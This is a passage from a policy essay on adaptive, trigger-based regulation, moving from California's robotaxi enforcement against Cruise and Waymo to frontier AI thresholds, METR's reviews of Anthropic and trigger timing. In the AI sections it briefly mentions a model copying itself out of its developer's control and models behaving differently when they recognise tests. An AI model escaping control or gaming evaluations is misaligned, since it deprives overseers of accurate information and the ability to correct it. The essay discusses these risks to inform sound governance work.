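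Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The result varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers first had to remove hundreds of duplicate records and many minor incidents that a human driver would not have reported. IIHS president David Harkey concluded that the reporting system wasn't good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

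A regulator could not use this kind of data to apply a trigger such as "two injury crashes per million miles", because it would know the number of crashes but not the miles driven. California's new rules require companies to report mileage, along with system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking, which should close much of this gap within the state.

### Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was running driverless taxis in San Francisco when it had a string of accidents in 2023. One car collided with a fire truck, and another rolled over a pedestrian whom a different car had hit. In October the California DMV shut down Cruise's operations statewide, according to *Reining in the Risks of Robotaxis*, an article in Governing by two RAND researchers. The company lost its permits for commercial service and driverless testing.

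Neither the RAND researchers nor the Assembly paper mentions a number of accidents or a crash rate at which Cruise would lose its permits. The department appears to have used its discretion after the event. It would have struggled to do otherwise with only the federal crash reports, which do not show whether Cruise's accidents were growing faster than its mileage.

The shutdown also differed from the Delft researchers' plan, which was to reassess the entire policy after a major incident, as if all automated taxis were a single system. California could stop one company and let Waymo continue because each company had its own permit. That seems a better arrangement when several firms use different technology. The broader Delft response makes more sense for a fault common to every company's cars.

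### The RAND proposal

The two RAND researchers, Hye Min Park and Fabian Villalobos, wrote their article the year after the Cruise shutdown. They proposed managing robotaxi risks with methods for decisions under deep uncertainty, a family that includes dynamic adaptive policymaking. They thought city officials, state agencies, companies and residents could agree on which warning signs to monitor, even if they never agree on whether robotaxis are safe. Their example was robotaxi crashes per mile, compared with those of Uber or Lyft in the same area. The parties could refine this measure as they learned more.

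Where such data is missing, Park and Villalobos suggested substitutes, including the number of vehicles, trips and users, traffic density, and whether the responsible agency can manage the risk. These mostly measure how many people a fault could affect and how well the authorities could respond. They don't distinguish a safe fleet from a dangerous one of the same size, but they could help a city decide how large a fleet to allow until better data is available. Like the Delft researchers, Park and Villalobos did not suggest a level at which anyone should act.

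### Waymo and the freeways

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In April and May 2026, 13 incidents occurred around freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026). Waymo paused its freeway service in May and filed a voluntary software recall with the federal regulator. It began restoring the rides on 29 July, first in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

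On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. The restriction applies to both the commercial and driverless-testing permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Although the order covered only California, Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. It kept driving on city streets.

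Again, officials acted on their own judgement after an event. A DMV spokesman, quoted in KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, said the department had found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars kept entering active construction zones. It had already imposed restrictions and corrective actions after similar incidents on 18 May. There is no sign that it had announced how many further incidents would lead it to ban Waymo's cars from freeways. Still, the department was hardly improvising, since it had tried a milder measure first and imposed a stricter one when the problem returned. Its April rules also allowed this kind of limit on where cars could operate.

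The cars' good crash record did not prevent the ban. Waymo calculates that over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The IIHS result for injury crashes, which covers a shorter period, is very close to the company's own. Waymo's human comparison rates exclude freeways, so its figures provide little evidence about safety on the roads where the DMV acted.

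Even a good freeway crash rate might not have raised an alarm about the Route 101 incident, in which three cars drove into a closure with workers present. Waymo said the incident caused no injuries or collisions, so if California had relied on crashes per mile, as Park and Villalobos suggested, the indicator would not have changed. The Delft plan does include technical failure as a signpost, but defines it so broadly that almost any fault would count. Entries into closed work zones would have been a useful signpost, and Waymo's recall had made that problem obvious by June.

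After the recall, the DMV could have announced that it would suspend freeway driving if a driverless car entered an active work zone again. This trigger would have applied on 5 November, only six days before the order took effect, because the department acted quickly anyway. More importantly, Waymo would have known the consequence in July, when it was deciding whether its software was ready to return. But a trigger limited to work zones would have missed the incident with the highway patrol, which involved a different fault and which officials were free to consider.

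Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that before lifting the ban, the DMV wants proof that Waymo's system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, but has given no timeline. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so the department could require it to pass a set number of work zones without an error. The Delft plan is no more precise about when a restriction would end. If opposition to the taxis persisted, Amsterdam would postpone them until there was enough public acceptance, but the plan doesn't define how much is enough.

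## Using signposts and triggers to regulate AI

California's regulators mostly decided how to respond to robotaxi incidents after they had happened. Several developers of the most capable AI models have, at least on paper, decided some of their responses beforehand. Their published frontier safety policies commit them to adding safeguards when their models reach stated levels of capability. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, says Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have clear internal triggers, but each policy governs only the company that wrote it. Proposals for governments to use triggers come partly from research on deep uncertainty and partly from legal scholars.

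### A registry of response plans

Mengesha, of the University of Amsterdam, draws on the Delft group's 2019 book and its paper on adaptation pathways. Mengesha argues that frontier safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and leave open what everyone should do if prevention fails. For example, a model might copy itself out of its developer's control but then fail to improve itself, and nobody would be sure how dangerous it was. Existing policies have no trigger for that case, so the developer, the cloud companies and the government might discuss it for the first time during the emergency.

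Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, which would work as follows:

1. An independent technical panel with rotating members writes a set of scenarios.
2. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies file plans for those scenarios. Each plan states what would make the organisation act, what it would do and what resources it has set aside.
3. A public authority compares the plans, which are dated and in a standard format, and points out gaps and overlaps.
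4. The participants hold drills, and the panel revises the scenarios in the light of drills and real incidents.

The scenarios could be public while the plans stay confidential.

In the Delft plans for Schiphol and the Amsterdam taxis, one authority writes the prepared responses and can check that they fit together. Nobody has that overview of the responses prepared for AI. A developer might expect a cloud provider to shut down a stolen model while the provider waits for a government order. The registry could expose such a mismatch before the responses are needed.

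Good plans could earn a company lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. A company might also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger was reached. The Delft vehicle plans have no such penalty and depend on officials keeping their word. But because companies would choose their own triggers, a bond would give them a reason to pick ones they never expect to reach. The authority would need staff who could recognise a lenient trigger and mark the plan down. Mengesha accepts that some organisations may file plans that they cannot or do not intend to carry out.

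Mengesha also recommends Robust Decision Making, which tests candidate policies in hundreds of simulated futures to find where they fail. For AI, analysts could simulate governments, developers and users as separate agents with their own goals. This would be much harder than simulating Schiphol, where noise and runway capacity follow fairly well-known relationships. Modellers would have to guess how a developer reacts to a new rule, which is one of the things a regulator most needs to know. Such a model could still reveal weak points in a plan, but it would be a poor basis for setting exact trigger levels.

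### Laws with built-in triggers

Skladany, in *Adaptive AI Laws*, proposes that legislators pass laws now that take effect only if AI develops in a certain way. Where they cannot tell whether AI will help or harm, they would write provisions for both outcomes. If jobs disappeared, the law might increase unemployment benefits and taxes on the rich, and if employment grew, it might improve sick leave. Skladany expects the capabilities of models to keep rising, and would regulate them with thresholds or sliding scales. Once models reached a set benchmark, for instance, developers could no longer train them on research about human weaknesses such as herd behaviour.

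Skladany sees a resemblance to the developers' voluntary commitments but considers those insufficient. They do not bind every company, they carry no penalties, and they let private firms decide how much safety is enough. Like the Delft researchers in their taxi plan, Skladany does not set numerical thresholds for the triggers. The employment trigger is also difficult because jobs can disappear for reasons unrelated to AI, although the people who lost them might need the benefits anyway.

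*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (George Washington University, September 2026) recommends adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies. Its main tools are retrospective and periodic reviews, which are closer to the familiar review clause than to a trigger. It adds scenario planning for rare but extreme outcomes.

Skladany cites none of the Delft work and takes the idea from American legal scholarship and the decision trees used in machine learning. Mengesha cites the Delft book but not the vehicle plans. No known AI proposal uses the plans for driver assistance, speed limiters or taxis as its model.

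### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a threshold in its safety policy for progress that AI itself has accelerated. The concern is that AI could speed up AI research until dangerous capabilities arrive before anyone has prepared for them. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects such a speed-up.

Anthropic does most of the monitoring itself. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the company's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Part of the evidence was an internal survey on the use of Anthropic's models, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report also relied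 substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

By August the question was whether AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. In its public report, the company said it had not. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was a speedup of just below two times, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

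METR published its own assessment on 5 November. Its researchers had interviewed staff and analysed internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The uncertainty range was about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

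With an estimate like that, nobody could say with confidence whether Anthropic had passed a trigger set at a factor of two. The answer also depends on whether the factor measures the total speedup or only AI's contribution to it. If models improve twice as fast and AI accounts for most but not all of the gain, AI's contribution is less than twofold.

Outsiders could not settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That is reasonable, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could spread the problem the threshold is about. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. A government inspector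 could have ruled on the full evidence without publishing it, but no inspector had that role.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. Acting on an expectation fits adaptive planning, because a trigger should come before the failure. But an expectation is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement, and the company alone decided that the threshold had been met.

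Anthropic can also change the threshold and the response. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, which the organisers of a critical public statement cited in November. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated research among the recent changes to its policy. Planners are supposed to revise triggers as they learn more, and a pause by one company may achieve little if its competitors carry on. But in the Amsterdam plan, the city monitors the taxis and decides how to respond, whereas Anthropic does both for its own models.

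### How early a trigger must come

A trigger also has to leave enough time for the response. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) measure progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the number of hours a skilled person would need. They found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks. Public models now reach up to 27 hours.

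Suppose a government wants a rule in force by the time AI can complete tasks of 320 hours, or eight working weeks. The figure is only illustrative, and nobody has shown that 320 hours is a dangerous level. If the rule takes 18 months to come into effect, the task length doubles five times in that time, growing by a factor of 32, so the government must start when AI can complete 10-hour tasks. In general, the trigger is the target divided by 2^(delay / doubling time). The table also shows the result for a doubling time of seven months, which METR reported in March 2025.

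| Delay before the rule takes effect | Doubling time | Growth during the delay | Trigger for a 320-hour target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 3.6 months | 32 times | 10 hours |
| 18 months | 7 months | about 6 times | about 54 hours |
| 3 months | 3.6 months | about 1.8 times | about 180 hours |
| 3 months | 7 months | about 1.3 times | about 240 hours |

Public models have already passed 10 hours. If the faster trend continues, they will reach 320 hours in about 13 months, roughly five months before an 18-month process that starts now would finish. Preparing responses in advance shortens this delay. If the legislature has already passed a law that an agency can bring into force within three months, the agency could wait until models reach 180 hours before starting.

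The calculation depends heavily on the doubling time. If officials had relied on the 2025 trend and set the trigger at 54 hours, their rule would, at the current pace, take effect when models could handle tasks of about 1,700 hours. Officials should therefore also treat the pace of progress as a signpost and move the trigger when the pace changes. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, cautions that the faster trend may partly reflect METR's choice of coding tasks, which AI companies focus on. Disputes over whether a model has reached the trigger also take time. Nearly four months, or about one doubling, passed between the July models that METR thought might have crossed Anthropic's threshold and the company's announcement.

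### Gaming the indicators

If costly rules apply above a certain score, a developer has a reason to keep its score down. It could test less thoroughly, or keep its strongest model for internal use if the rules cover only released ones. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* treats circumvention as something regulators of new technologies should expect. Models may also distort the results by behaving differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's August risk assessment lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

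The best defence against manipulation is probably to use several signposts that are hard for a developer to manipulate together. Mengesha wants some triggers to depend on effects outside the company, such as harm to society. Developers have less control over these effects, but the effects tend to appear late, much like the flights KLM had already moved in the Schiphol example. Internal records of how quickly research is advancing give earlier warning, but only if outsiders can see them.

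That makes access at least as important as the choice of indicator, and even one company gave different reviewers different levels of access. Two weeks before METR published its assessment based on internal data, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, but a developer with something to hide could use such rights. A regulator would need its own legal right to inspect the evidence.

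### Harm that cannot be undone

If someone uses a model to create and release a dangerous virus, stricter rules afterwards will not undo the release. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025), which also cites the Delft book, argues that regulators may understand an AI system's effects only when it is too late to intervene, and suggests acting on incomplete evidence. For example, a government could tighten safety standards as soon as experts testing a model for dangerous abilities report interim results.

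Kolt and colleagues compare this to closing borders in a pandemic, which works best before the disease has spread. When harm spreads through connected systems, delay multiplies the damage, while the losses from extra safeguards often only add up. This is a good argument for setting triggers low where harm could spread quickly. It is weaker where the safeguard would delay something like medical research, because the losses from that delay can also multiply.

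Even a low trigger is useless if a capability arrives without warning. Kolt and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. Earlier models had solved 2% of them, and then OpenAI's o3 model solved over 25%. A trigger at 10% would have given no advance notice.

Safeguards against irreversible harm that may come suddenly belong in the initial plan. The Delft method allows for this through hedging actions. For example, a developer can protect a trained model's files against theft before anyone knows how dangerous the model is, because better security triggered by a theft would come too late.

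### Legal certainty

Companies need to know what the law will require before they invest. EU courts also require that rules let people know the extent of their obligations. If officials can change a rule whenever an indicator moves, companies may struggle to plan, and enforcement may become arbitrary.

Fixed rules can also fail. The European Commission's first draft of the EU's AI Act, from April 2021, sorted AI systems by their purpose, such as education or law enforcement. This didn't suit the general-purpose models that became popular after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, since the same model could help with a diagnosis or write a story. Legislators added a separate chapter for such models. This was a reassessment in Delft terms, and it was relatively easy because the Act had not yet passed.

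Skladany argues that triggers can increase certainty, because developers know in advance how the rules will change. That is true only if the triggers are precise. The AI Act requires annual reviews of its lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices, but as Kolt and colleagues point out, it is unclear what information would lead the EU to add a system to the high-risk list or remove one. They see advantages in this vagueness, since open-ended standards let regulators respond to developments that detailed rules did not anticipate.

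A law could combine triggers with regulatory discretion by treating the triggers as a minimum. Developers would know what obligation they faced if they crossed a trigger, and the regulator could still act on unlisted dangers, provided it gave its reasons and the developer could appeal. California used that kind of discretion after the Waymo incident with the highway patrol.

### Governments that do not act

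A government may also fail to act when a trigger is reached, or abolish the plan before then. In October 2023, a US executive order introduced reporting requirements for AI companies. Kolt and colleagues note that President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Chan and Huamani report that his administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety.

Skladany would make the response automatic. Once a trigger is in statute, the obligation takes effect when AI reaches the threshold, without a new political decision, and opponents have to pass another law to stop it. But somebody still has to certify that AI has reached the threshold, and an agency without staff or political support may not enforce the obligation.

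A false alarm can also trigger an automatic rule. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax the standards. One compromise would be a temporary measure that takes effect automatically and expires after, say, 90 days unless the regulator extends it. This would give officials time to examine the evidence while the restriction is in place.

California's officials acted against Cruise and Waymo in response to incidents on public roads. Faster research inside an AI company produces no such public event, and restricting a leading developer could cost far more than keeping taxis off freeways. Developers also have reasons not to slow down alone. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models, even though his own company was speeding up. A legal trigger that bound every developer would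 remove the fear of losing ground to domestic competitors, but not to foreign ones.
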